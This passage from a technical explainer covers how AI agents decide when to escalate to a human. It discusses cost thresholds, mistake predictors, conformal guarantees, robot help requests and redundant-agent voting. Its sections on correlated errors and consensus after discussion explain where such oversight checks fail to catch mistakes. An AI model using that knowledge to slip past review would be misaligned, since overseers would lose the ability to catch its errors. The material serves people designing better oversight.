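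Each prompt included a fact indicating how accurate the model's prediction was likely to be, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans. After making its prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate the decision to a person. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rate at different levels of accuracy, and took the accuracy where the line crossed 50% as that model's implicit threshold.

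The last column below applies the cost formula in reverse. For each threshold, it shows the ratio of the cost of a mistake to the cost of a review that would make that threshold the best one.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of a mistake, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
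| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its decisions even if it were certain to be right. None of these thresholds is wrong, since the prompts didn't mention costs. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would get an agent that acts as if mistakes mattered about a fifth as much, without anyone having decided that. Caution didn't consistently increase or decrease with model size. All eight models are now older ones, so the exact figures matter less than the size of the differences.

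The researchers then removed the accuracy information and used each model's escalation rate to infer the model's estimate of its own accuracy. This estimate was too high in 66% of 304 combinations of model and situation. If the errors went equally in both directions, the share would be about 50%, so overconfidence was common but far from universal. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and a real accuracy of 78%. In individual situations, though, its estimate ranged from 38 points too low, on loans, to 27 points too high, on toxic comments. The method assumes that a model applies the same threshold with and without the accuracy information, which may not be true.

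Telling a model the costs can help, particularly if it also reasons before deciding. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as a review, which makes the best threshold 75%. The table shows how often each model made the right choice between acting and escalating:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy information only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
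| With costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The prompts in the first and third rows left out the 4-to-1 ratio that the researchers used to judge the models, so those scores partly reflect missing information. Comparing the second and fourth rows is fairer because both prompts included the ratio. Between those rows, extra reasoning added about 15 points for Qwen and 11 for GPT-5-mini.

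Fine-tuning worked even better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on examples of reading the accuracy from the prompt, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalating if the result was above 1. It then made the right choice in almost every test, including all those on film preferences, which were absent from its training. But when the prompts contained no accuracy information, its score fell to about 84%. The model made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with it.

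Even 84% overstates the model's skill, because it is an average over cost ratios from 2 to 50. At a ratio of 50, the threshold is 98%, so any guess between 75% and 85% leads to escalation, which is usually right. At a ratio of 4, where the guess matters, the score was only 48% to 68%. The training taught the model to apply the formula, which a line of ordinary code could do just as well, but not to estimate its own accuracy, so a company still has to get that estimate from somewhere else.

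### A second model that predicts mistakes

The score can come from a model like the one in the running example. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for content moderation, where a language model decides whether a post or video breaks a rule. The predictor is a linear model whose inputs include the probabilities of the language model's possible answers, the language model's stated confidence, and whether it reported that the evidence or the rule was unclear. The predictor estimates the probability that the language model's answer is right, and the system sends the post or video to a person if that probability is below a threshold.

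The reports of unclear evidence and unclear rules also help decide whom to call. A video with a missing transcript can go to a senior reviewer, while a case that the rules don't cover can go to the people who write the rules. If an ordinary reviewer handled that case, it would settle one post but leave the gap in the rules.

On a set of English texts, the combined signals predicted mistakes better than any single signal. With GPT-4o-mini as the moderator, the AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.84 for the best simple score. On videos in 12 languages, the results were mixed, and for one model the AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.68.

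Bachar and colleagues also report large savings, but their cost formula overstates them. The full cost is the cost of the reviews plus the cost of the mistakes that get through. Their formula also subtracts the cost of the mistakes that reviewers catch, so each catch counts twice. For GPT-4o-mini, they report that the cost fell from $127 with no reviews to $38 with the predictor, a saving of 70%.

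We can recalculate the saving from the paper's F1 scores and review counts. The test set had about 900 items, and the moderator was wrong on 150. The predictor sent 148 items to people, of which about 105 were mistakes, so about 45 mistakes got through. If a mistake costs 1, a review costs 0.64, so the total cost is 45 + 0.64 × 148 ≈ 140. Accepting every answer would cost 150, so the real saving is about 7%. Using only the margin between the two most likely answers as the score sent 331 items to people and caught about 117 mistakes, for a total cost of 245.

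The saving is small mainly because a review cost 64% as much as a mistake. A review is then worthwhile only if the item is more than 64% likely to be a mistake, so the threshold for the chance of being right should be 36%, but the thresholds chosen with the paper's formula were close to 50%. With GPT-4o as the moderator, only about 57% of the reviewed items were mistakes, and by the same calculation the system cost more than having no reviews. In the running example, where a mistake costs 25 times as much as a review, an equally good predictor would save far more.

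### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A company may find it easier to choose an acceptable error rate than to put a price on every mistake. It can then use a set of labelled examples, called a calibration set, to find a threshold that meets the target with high probability. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system that does this with conformal prediction for robots that use a language model to plan.

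Suppose someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there are a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. These probabilities may be badly calibrated, so KnowNo uses the calibration set to decide how low a probability an option can have and still be worth considering:

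1. People label the right option in 400 example situations.
2. For each situation, the system records 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. A high value means that the model had nearly dismissed the right answer.
3. The system sorts the 400 values from lowest to highest. For a target of 85%, it takes the value at position 0.85 × 401, rounded up, which is the 341st.
4. If that value is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

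If only one option remains, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks a person to choose. For example, if the probabilities are 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal one, both remain and the robot asks. If they are 0.90 and 0.05, only the plastic bowl remains, so the robot acts without asking.

In a new situation, there is at least an 85% chance that the options kept include the right one. That figure is an average over all the calibration sets people might have collected, so a single unlucky set could do worse. Ren and colleagues therefore set the cut-off as if aiming for about 89%, which gives a 99% chance that the 85% target holds for the set they have. For tasks with several steps, they calibrate on whole sequences, using the lowest probability the model gave to a right option at any step.

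The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but a poor model has to ask more often. In tests on kitchen tasks, KnowNo asked for help in 67% of cases with the language model PaLM 2 and in 86% with the weaker GPT-3.5. The guarantee also doesn't limit the number of questions. When a real robot arm sorted toy food with a target of 75%, it completed 74% of tasks, compared with 38% without help. It asked a person at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials.

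Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, offer a different guarantee, which covers only the decisions that the system makes without a person. Their system uses language models to judge which of two responses people would prefer. A cheap model judges first and passes the comparison to a stronger one if its confidence is below a threshold. If no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict, and in practice a person would have to decide. The guarantee is that

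P(the model agrees with people, given that its confidence is above the threshold) ≥ 1 − α,

and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set.

The method uses about 500 labelled comparisons to set the threshold, starting with a very strict one and lowering it step by step. At each step, it counts how often the model disagreed with people on the comparisons above the threshold, then calculates an upper limit for the true disagreement rate. It stops before that limit exceeds α. With α and δ both at 10%, and 200 comparisons above the threshold, the method allows at most 14 disagreements, or 7%, which leaves a margin in case the sample's disagreement rate is lower than the true rate by chance.

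The margin makes a large difference. Jung and colleagues tested their method on summaries over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a target of 90% agreement. The method met the target in 90.8% of the splits and gave a verdict on 55.7% of the comparisons. With GPT-4 alone, accepting any threshold that had less than 10% disagreement in the sample met the target in only 47.5% of splits, and trusting GPT-4 whenever its own confidence was above 90% met it in 42%.

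Neither guarantee is much use for the running example without some changes. Since 99% of the agents' actions are already right, a target of 99% requires no reviews. A target of 99.9% would be more useful, but KnowNo's basic procedure then needs at least 999 labelled examples. With fewer, it has to keep every option, so the agent would ask a person every time. Both guarantees also count all mistakes equally and hold only on average, so a system can meet its target while always failing at one rare kind of action where mistakes are serious.

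They also assume that the calibration examples and the later cases are random draws from the same distribution. If the company updates its agents, gives them a new tool or takes on a different type of customer, the guarantee no longer holds, though the threshold may still work. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on responses from one group of language models and tested on responses from another, the system still met its target more than 90% of the time. But a new model that writes similar answers is a fairly mild change compared with an agent that starts making payments.

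A company can break the same assumption by calibrating on its ordinary review labels, which mostly come from actions with high risk scores. The calibration set has to be a random sample, and the company has to collect a new one after any significant change. KnowNo also assumes that people always choose the right option when the robot asks, and that the robot can carry out the chosen step.

### Robots that call a person while they act

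Robotics researchers have studied when a robot should ask a person for help for more than a decade, mostly in imitation learning, where a robot learns by copying an expert. A robot that has only seen an expert drive well has no examples of how to recover from a mistake. When it makes a small steering error, it reaches a position the expert never visited, where it is likely to make a larger error.

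DAgger, introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), deals with this by collecting labels in the situations that the learner itself gets into. The learner drives some or all of the time, the expert labels every situation with the action the expert would have taken, and the learner trains on all the labels so far. The cycle then repeats. Later methods keep this cycle but differ in when they call the expert and what the expert provides:

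| Method | What triggers a call | What the label is |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Nothing, since the expert labels every situation | The action the expert would have taken |
| SafeDAgger | A prediction that the learner's action will differ too much from the expert's | The expert's action while in control |
| EnsembleDAgger | A large difference from the expert's action, or disagreement within a committee | The expert's action at every step |
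| ThriftyDAgger | An unfamiliar situation, or a low chance of finishing the task | A period of human control |
| VR-DAgger | A failed run, searched afterwards for its most uncertain moments | A demonstration of the rest of the task |

Labelling every situation is tiring, and the labels can be poor. Zhang and Cho (2016) point out in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that people steer badly when the car doesn't respond to them, which is what happens when the learner is driving. Their method, SafeDAgger, adds a second network that uses the camera image to predict whether the learner's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. If so, the expert takes over, and only those images get labels. Zhang and Cho set the threshold so that it flagged about a fifth of the initial training images.

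Zhang and Cho tested the method in a racing simulator, with a rule-based program as the expert. Both SafeDAgger and DAgger trained on 70,000 additional labelled images, but DAgger's were selected at random. After three rounds, the SafeDAgger driver completed the test tracks perfectly, while DAgger improved more slowly. The second network also worked as a safeguard when it could hand control to the expert. With this safeguard, the car completed every lap even before any extra training, and the expert drove 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic.

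A single limit on how far the learner's action may differ from the expert's can be too strict on an open road and too loose beside a wall. In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) therefore added a second condition based on a committee of neural networks. The learner may act only if the networks' average action is close to the expert's and the variance between their actions is low. They reason that experts avoid danger, so a situation unlike anything in the expert's demonstrations is more likely to be dangerous. The method makes learning safer but does not reduce the number of labels needed, because the expert has to supply an action at every step, as *CubeDAgger* (2025) notes.

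A familiar situation can still be difficult, however. A robot may have seen many demonstrations of threading a ring over a peg and still get the ring stuck. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) calls a person if either of two scores, novelty or risk, is too high. Novelty is the variance among the outputs of a committee of networks. Risk is 1 minus the estimated chance that the robot will finish the task, with later success counting for less. The person then controls the robot until its proposed actions are close to the person's and the risk has fallen below a second, lower threshold. The gap between the two risk thresholds prevents control from passing back and forth every few seconds.

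The method sets its thresholds from how often the company wants to call a person. If the target is 1% of steps, each threshold is the score that 1% of past situations exceeded. In the ring task, novelty triggered a call at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. Each rate was close to the target, but together they called a person at up to 1.94% of steps, nearly twice the target. A company that uses several triggers has to divide the target rate between them or set one threshold for the combined score.

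After training, ThriftyDAgger's robot completed the ring task without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 when people had decided for themselves when to step in during training, and 24 for SafeDAgger. Leaving out either novelty or risk reduced ThriftyDAgger's successes to 49. Part of its advantage over the other two methods may come from longer demonstrations, since people supplied about 44 actions per training run with ThriftyDAgger and 20 or fewer with the others. But the version without novelty received 35 and still did much worse than the full method.

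Hoque and colleagues also had ten people supervise three simulated robots. With ThriftyDAgger, people played a memory game while supervising, and the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session with 7.9 interventions. When people watched all three robots and chose when to intervene, the robots completed 5.1 tasks with 10.6 interventions, even though people had no game to distract them. An imperfect automatic trigger may therefore be better than relying on a person to notice trouble when supervising several agents at once.

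Training a committee of today's large robot models takes a lot of computation. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a single model's internal representations to measure how far a situation is from the training demonstrations. This score did about as well as disagreement between two models at choosing new demonstrations, and its fastest version took about a fiftieth of the time to calculate.

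They also tested it for deciding when to call for help. Under a fixed budget, the robot handed its most uncertain situations to a stronger model, which stood in for a person. The researchers measured how much more often the stronger model succeeded in those situations, so a call earned no credit if both models would have failed. The cost formula needs the same correction, because a review is only worthwhile if the reviewer is likely to do better than the agent.

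If the only aim is to train the robot, the system can wait until a run is over before calling a person. In *VR-DAgger* (Zurbrügg, Portela and colleagues, 2026), a robot hand practises in simulation with nobody watching. After each failed run, the system uses a ten-member dropout committee to measure the robot's uncertainty at every moment. It selects the three most uncertain moments and shows a person a two-second clip of each. The person picks the clip that most needs correcting, takes control from that point using a virtual-reality headset, and demonstrates the rest of the task.

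The clip method took 10 to 13 seconds per demonstration, compared with 17 to 21 when people watched whole failed runs and chose the moment themselves, a reduction of about 40%. The resulting robots performed about equally well. With 100 corrections, the clip method succeeded more often at moving a pan (72% against 67%), but less often at opening a drawer (86% against 92%) and turning a valve (92% against 98%) from difficult starting positions. The method depends on failures being harmless and easy to recognise, as they are in a simulator and might be in a test copy of a company's systems.

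## Disagreement between redundant agents as a reason to call a person

A company needs labels to check whether a score is accurate, but disagreement between agents can reveal mistakes without them. If a question has exactly one right answer and two agents give different answers, at least one is wrong. A company can use this fact by running redundant agents, which means giving several agents the same task or decision separately and comparing their outputs.

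### What a disagreement proves

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, starts with two experts who take the same test. They can't both have a perfect score if they differ on any question, but agreement on every question doesn't rule out any score, so both may have got everything wrong.

Disagreements between two agents put a lower limit on the number of mistakes they have made. Suppose two agents judge whether each of 10,000 actions is acceptable, and they differ on 300. Exactly one agent is wrong in each of those cases, so at least one of them has made 150 or more mistakes, an error rate of at least 1.5%. If a company tolerates an error rate of 1%, it knows that at least one agent exceeds it, though not which one.

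*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) describes an alarm that uses only how often each agent gave each label. It goes off if no possible set of right answers would let every agent meet a minimum standard. If the standard is to judge at least a share *x* of the safe actions correctly, and at least the same share of the unsafe ones, two agents can't both meet it when the numbers of actions they call safe differ by more than 1 − *x* of the total. For example, Turan's pragmatic and cautious simulated reviewers called 87 and 45 of the same 125 actions safe, a difference of 34% of the total. If each action has one right label, at least one of these reviewers misjudged a third or more of the safe actions or a third or more of the unsafe ones.

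Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues compare their alarm to a smoke detector, which can't identify the cause of the smoke. The alarm also can't prove that all the agents are working properly, because agents that fail in the same way don't set it off.

Using disagreement to find mistakes has three requirements:

- **One right answer.** If a customer would be equally happy with a meeting on Tuesday or Wednesday, two agents can choose different days without either being wrong.
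- **Comparable outputs.** The agents need the same question and the same information, and the company needs a way to tell whether two outputs amount to the same thing.
- **Separate work.** Two different answers still can't both be right if the agents have talked, but agents that copy each other rarely differ, so fewer of their mistakes show up.

Agreement between agents is much weaker evidence than disagreement. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which describes a system for testing many models on the same application, explains that models share training data and default choices. In one migration task, the system had accepted a wrong translation without warning. The mistake was discovered only because a second model, which was being tested as a way to save money, produced something different.

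### From five proposals to one decision

A company can turn this into a procedure for deciding when to call a person:

1. The system pauses before an action and gives five agents the same instructions and the same record of the task so far.
2. Each agent proposes an action without seeing the other proposals.
3. The system groups the proposals that would have the same effect.
4. It divides the size of the largest group by five to get the level of agreement.
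5. If agreement is at least 80%, the system carries out that group's action. Otherwise, a person decides.

Suppose a customer reports that a $40 lamp, the only item in order 1001, arrived broken. The agents make these proposals:

| Agent | Proposal | Group |
|---|---|---|
| A | Refund $40 for order 1001 | Full refund |
| B | Refund $40.00 for order 1001, with the note "damaged" | Full refund |
| C | Refund all items in order 1001 | Full refund |
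| D | Refund $25 for order 1001 | Partial refund |
| E | Send a new lamp | Replacement |

The five texts are all different, so comparing them word for word gives only 20% agreement. Grouping them by effect gives a 3–1–1 split and 60% agreement, which is still below the threshold, so a person decides. If the shop's rules allow only one remedy in this case, at least two agents are wrong. The majority may be wrong too, for instance if only agent D noticed that the customer had already received a $15 discount.

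*AppCopilot* (2025), a system for agents that operate phones, votes in two stages, first on the type of action and then on its details. In this example, four of the five agents propose a refund, so the first vote reaches 80% agreement, but only three of the four agree on the amount. A company that checked agreement only on the type of action would pay the refund without calling anyone. For positions on a screen, AppCopilot combines the proposals by taking their geometric centre. Averaging the refund amounts would be a bad way to choose one, because it would give $36.25, which no agent proposed.

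With five votes, the threshold has only a few useful settings. Suppose each agent is independently wrong on 1% of actions, and agents that are right always propose the same action. At least one agent then dissents on about 490 of the day's 10,000 actions, more than twice the review budget. If the company calls a person only when two or more agents dissent, about 10 actions a day need review. It could use the other 190 reviews for the single-dissenter cases with the most money at stake. Real agents share many of their mistakes, so these numbers illustrate the choice of threshold but don't predict how many mistakes people would catch by reviewing disagreements.

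Five agents also cost about five times as much to run as one, so a company might use this procedure only for actions such as large payments.

### Different proposals that are not mistakes

A system that called a person whenever the exact text of the agents' proposals differed would call one almost every time. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that repeated runs of the same agent produced identical written outputs less than 5% of the time, even when the agent had used the same tools in the same order.

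Looser comparisons avoid these false alarms but can hide real differences. *AgentLens* (2026), which compares the work of coding agents, treats commands from the search programs grep and rg as the same action if more than half of the distinct words in the two commands appear in both. It treats two file reads as equivalent if at least 30% of their lines overlap. These rules may suit searches but would be dangerous for payments. "Refund order 1001 amount 40" and "refund order 1002 amount 40" share four of their six distinct words, so the word-overlap rule would count refunds to two different customers as agreement. Comparing effects is safer where possible, for example by listing the files each proposed command would delete.

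How much detail to compare between agents' actions depends on the tools. In *GraphACM*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured agreement across ten runs of each task and used it to predict whether the agent would succeed in at least half of them. The average AUROC was 0.811 when actions had to match in both name and details, and 0.794 when only the names had to match. In the ALFWorld household tasks, "go to" made up 41% to 60% of the steps, so ignoring the destination hid important differences. But in a set of tasks where the agents used between 173 and 227 different functions, comparing only the names worked slightly better.

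The method compares actions only when the runs have reached the same situation. If one run's fifth step responds to something that another run encounters at step eight, comparing their fifth steps makes no sense. For each shared situation, the method calculates the fraction of pairs of runs that chose the same action.

In one of their examples, an agent had to put a saltshaker on a cabinet, and all ten runs succeeded. Five runs began by looking around and five went straight to a countertop, so only 20 of the 45 possible pairs agreed on the first action, a score of 0.44. The procedure above would often have called a person, which would have been a false alarm because both first actions worked.

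Disagreement over the next step may predict errors much less well than disagreement over the result. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 HotpotQA questions. When agreement on the second action was used to predict whether the majority's final answer was right, the AUROC was only 0.49 to 0.60. Measures based on complete runs reached 0.62 to 0.78, but they aren't available in time to stop an action.

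Correct systems can disagree even when a task seems to have only one answer. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) shows that nothing can guarantee consistent results from separately written versions of the same program when they compare numbers of limited precision. Suppose refunds of $100 or more need approval. One agent converts a price from euros and gets $99.996, while another rounds it to $100.00. The first pays the refund and the second asks for approval, although neither has misunderstood the task.

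A company can avoid some false alarms by having one agent propose an action and asking the other four whether it is acceptable, instead of asking all five what they would do. Several actions may be acceptable, but a clear rule gives only one right verdict on each. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) offers a check that needs less computation, which measures how improbable the words of one model's answer are under a second model. This score predicted mistakes on knowledge and maths questions better than the first model's own uncertainty did. But like an agent's own token probabilities, it depends on a command's wording rather than its effect.

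### Why agents should vote before they talk

Letting the agents discuss their answers can weaken disagreement as a signal of error. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) had three agents analyse medical exam questions separately and vote. The agents then read a shared summary of their analyses and voted again. The researchers tested three models on questions in English and Vietnamese, and compared how well each set of votes predicted mistakes in the same final answer. The AUROC was 0.62 to 0.69 for the first votes and 0.54 to 0.57 for the second.

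The second vote, taken after the agents consult, doesn't show which questions they first disagreed on. When all three agents agreed after consultation on an English question, the final answer was right in 81% to 94% of cases if they had also agreed before, but in only 58% to 63% if they had started with a 2–1 split. A threshold based on the second vote treats both groups the same. When the lone dissenter had the only right answer, it switched to the majority's wrong answer in 59% to 72% of cases.

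The effect on review can be large. For one model on the English questions, Nguyen and colleagues kept the 80% of answers with the highest agreement and left the rest for a clinician. The error rate among the answers they kept was 10.2% when they ranked by the first votes and 15.5% when they ranked by the second.

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, found an even sharper loss of disagreement among seven models that judged whether pieces of code were correct. After the models saw one another's verdicts and reasons once, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. These figures cover only the 291 pieces of code for which every model gave a readable verdict in every round, and those were easier than average.

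In a control experiment, Shu asked the models to reconsider without showing them any other verdicts, and this alone produced about 80% of the rise in unanimity seen with discussion. A company should therefore save each agent's first vote before asking it to reconsider, even if the agents never communicate.

The agents can still discuss their answers after the company has saved their votes. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) found that when at least one other agent had the right answer, helpful changes of mind outnumbered harmful ones. But in *From Debate to Decision* (2026), 469 of the 1,963 questions on which agents first disagreed (23.9%) ended with all of them agreeing on a wrong answer. In the medical experiment, a majority vote over five separate answers from one model was about 1 to 4 percentage points more accurate on the English questions than consultation, which needed nine model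 calls.

### Outvoting the minority or showing the split to a person

Once the votes are in, a company can carry out the majority's choice or treat the split as a reason to call a person. Mehta compared the accuracy of a majority vote over three runs with accuracy on only those questions where all three runs agreed:

| Model | One run | Majority of three | All three agree | Share of questions where all agree |
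|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Taking the majority answer raised accuracy by at most 2 points. Mehta attributes this to systematic errors, where an early wrong step leads several runs to the same wrong answer. Setting aside questions on which the runs disagreed raised accuracy on the rest by 6 to 14 points for three of the models, but by only about 1 point for Gemini.

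The table's figures for GPT-5 imply that a single run was wrong on about 31% of the split questions, compared with 12% of the questions where all three runs agreed. Checking every split question would mean reviewing 45% of the total and would catch about two thirds of the errors, while a random sample of the same size would catch 45%. The single run would still have been right on most of the questions reviewed.

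Showing the split to a person also preserves right answers that a vote would discard. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested teams of ten agents on hard maths and knowledge questions. At least one agent had the right answer up to 32.3 percentage points more often than the vote did. In the lamp example, a majority vote would result in paying the full $40, and nobody would see agent D's point about the discount. A reviewer who sees all three options and the reasons for them can check whether the discount exists.

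### What the pattern of a split can predict

Vote counts leave out the agents' reasons. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) tested whether those reasons help identify online comments that people would disagree about. They prompted one model to act as five agents, focused respectively on harm, context, community norms, free expression and the law. Each agent decided whether to keep or remove a comment and explained why. To measure how similar the explanations were, the researchers used a separate model to turn them into lists of numbers.

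They sorted 1,000 comments into four groups, counting the agents' verdicts as the same if at least four agreed. The last column shows how much human annotators had disagreed about the comments, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Agents' reasons | Agents' verdicts | Comments | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Same | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Same | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar | Split | 127 | 0.81 |
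| Different | Split | 635 | 0.73 |

People disagreed most on comments where the agents gave similar reasons but reached opposite verdicts. A signal based on the four groups had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for vote entropy, for identifying the quarter of comments with the most human disagreement.

Vote entropy was unlikely to do well here. With five agents and two possible verdicts, every split in the table must be 3–2, so 762 of the 1,000 comments had the same vote entropy. Five coin tosses would produce a 3–2 split only 62.5% of the time, so the prompts apparently pushed the agents toward opposite verdicts. A company that called a person for every split would have to review about three quarters of the comments.

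There is also limited evidence that, when agents reach different verdicts, it matters whether their reasons are similar. *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans*, by Wawer and Chudziak, describes an earlier test on 600 comments in which human disagreement averaged 0.81 when the agents' reasons were similar and 0.76 when they were different, a gap that was not statistically significant. More importantly, both tests were about predicting disagreement among annotators, not error. If people disagree about a comment because they value free expression differently, there may be no right answer, and a split among the agents doesn't prove that any of them made a mistake.

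*DISCOUQ* (Jiang, 2026) used the pattern of disagreement between agents to predict whether the majority was right. Five agents, running the same model with different roles, answered 2,750 questions from four tests. When they disagreed, the model read their explanations and scored features such as how much evidence the two sides shared, how strong the minority's argument was, and how confident the majority sounded. A simple statistical model, trained on questions with known answers, combined these scores with the vote count.

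| Method | Mean AUROC | Mean calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Vote count | 0.770 | 8.4 points |
| One model reads all five answers | 0.791 | 9.8 points |
| Features of the disagreement | 0.802 | 3.6 points |

Jiang's method improves AUROC modestly over vote counting. The calibration comparison gives it an advantage, because it learned from known answers while the other two methods used raw scores. Its AUROC stayed at 0.802 when it trained on three of the tests and predicted the fourth, so a company might be able to reuse labels from one kind of task for another.

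The method did worse where mistakes were rare. On a set of science questions that the agents answered correctly about 96% of the time, its AUROC was 0.766, below 0.796 for vote counting and 0.868 for the model that read all five answers. It may also do worse in the running example, where 99% of actions are right.

On one test, changing the agents helped more than analysing their reasons. When Jiang replaced two of the five agents with agents that used a different model, the AUROC of the plain vote count rose from 0.798 to 0.881 on questions about common misconceptions. The mixed team disagreed slightly less often, but its disagreements were more informative. On a second test, the AUROC rose only from 0.647 to 0.675.

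The two studies suggest different responses to agents that share evidence but reach different conclusions. In the moderation study, this pattern marked the comments that people disagreed about most. Jiang found that it was a fairly good sign that the majority was right. Among questions with close votes on one test, the majority was right 60% of the time when the agents shared most of their evidence and differed only in their conclusions, and 25% of the time when they shared little evidence. The 25% figure comes from only eight questions. If the agents agree on the facts of the broken lamp but not on the remedy, a manager may need to clarify the refund policy. If only one agent has seen the discount, a reviewer needs to check the order.

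## Mistakes that redundant agents share

The company called a person about the broken lamp because its five agents made three different proposals. If all five had proposed the full refund, the system would have paid it, even if the customer had already received a discount. False agreement occurs when two models accept the same wrong item. Comparing their outputs can't reveal it, so the rate of false agreement limits how many mistakes a company can catch by calling a person when agents disagree.

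### How often two models accept the same wrong action

The rate depends on how often each model is wrong and how much their mistakes overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express this as a formula. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of wrong actions that the two models accept, and ρ the correlation between their mistakes. The share of wrong actions that both accept is

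FA = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))√(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance if the mistakes were independent, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. FA can't exceed the smaller of the two error rates. The share of the better model's mistakes that the other model exposes by disagreeing is

1 − FA/min(*p*₁, *p*₂).

Suppose two models check the 100 wrong actions in the running example, and one accepts 10 of them while the other accepts 5. The table shows what happens at different correlations:

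| Correlation | Wrong actions that both accept | Share of the better model's mistakes exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 90% |
| 0.26 | 2.2 | 56% |
| 0.36 | 2.9 | 43% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5.0 | 0% |

The error rates are the same in every row, so a company that knows only how accurate its models are can't tell whether disagreement will expose nearly all of the better model's mistakes or none of them.

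If both models have the same error rate *p*, the share of each model's mistakes that disagreement exposes simplifies to (1 − *p*)(1 − ρ), which is close to 1 − ρ when *p* is small. Making accurate models more accurate leaves fewer shared mistakes, but disagreement still exposes about the same share unless the correlation ρ also changes.

### Why a different model family may not help much

An obvious way to reduce the correlation is to use models from different families (series of related models, such as Llama or Qwen). Gorbett and colleagues tested this by having 15 models from five families judge whether claims from five datasets were true. The researchers read each model's verdict from its internal state using a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled claims.

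With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, and false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. On average, disagreement exposed only about 40% of the better probe's mistakes.

The effect was small partly because the probes had high average error rates, roughly 17% to 21%. At those rates, many mistakes overlap by chance, and correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement. The mixed pairs also included weaker models that had no relatives in the experiment. Excluding those models removed the difference in accuracy, but mixing families still reduced false agreement by only about one percentage point with one probe and not at all with the other.

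Correlation matters more when mistakes are rarer. At the error rates in the table above, reducing it from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the number of shared mistakes by almost a quarter. But accuracy can still matter more than family. Suppose the company's main model accepts 10 of the 100 wrong actions, and it can choose between two checkers:

- A checker from another family also accepts 10, with a correlation of 0.26. Both models then accept 3.3 wrong actions on average.
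- A checker from the same family accepts only 5, with a correlation of 0.36. Both models then accept 2.9.

The more accurate checker is better here, even though its mistakes are more like the main model's. In the experiment, false agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs and datasets, so whether two models belong to the same family is a weak predictor of how a particular pair will do.

### A lower limit that needs no labels

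Measuring false agreement normally requires people to label the actions that both models accept. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove, without labels, that some shared mistakes exist. They ask each model separately about two opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both share a mistake.

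The share of pairs in which both models accept both claims is a lower limit on the rate of false agreement. The paper calls this share the consistency floor. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6% while the real rate of false agreement is 10%. In the other 4, at least one model rejects the true claim. If both reject it, each has accepted one claim and rejected the other, as two correct models would.

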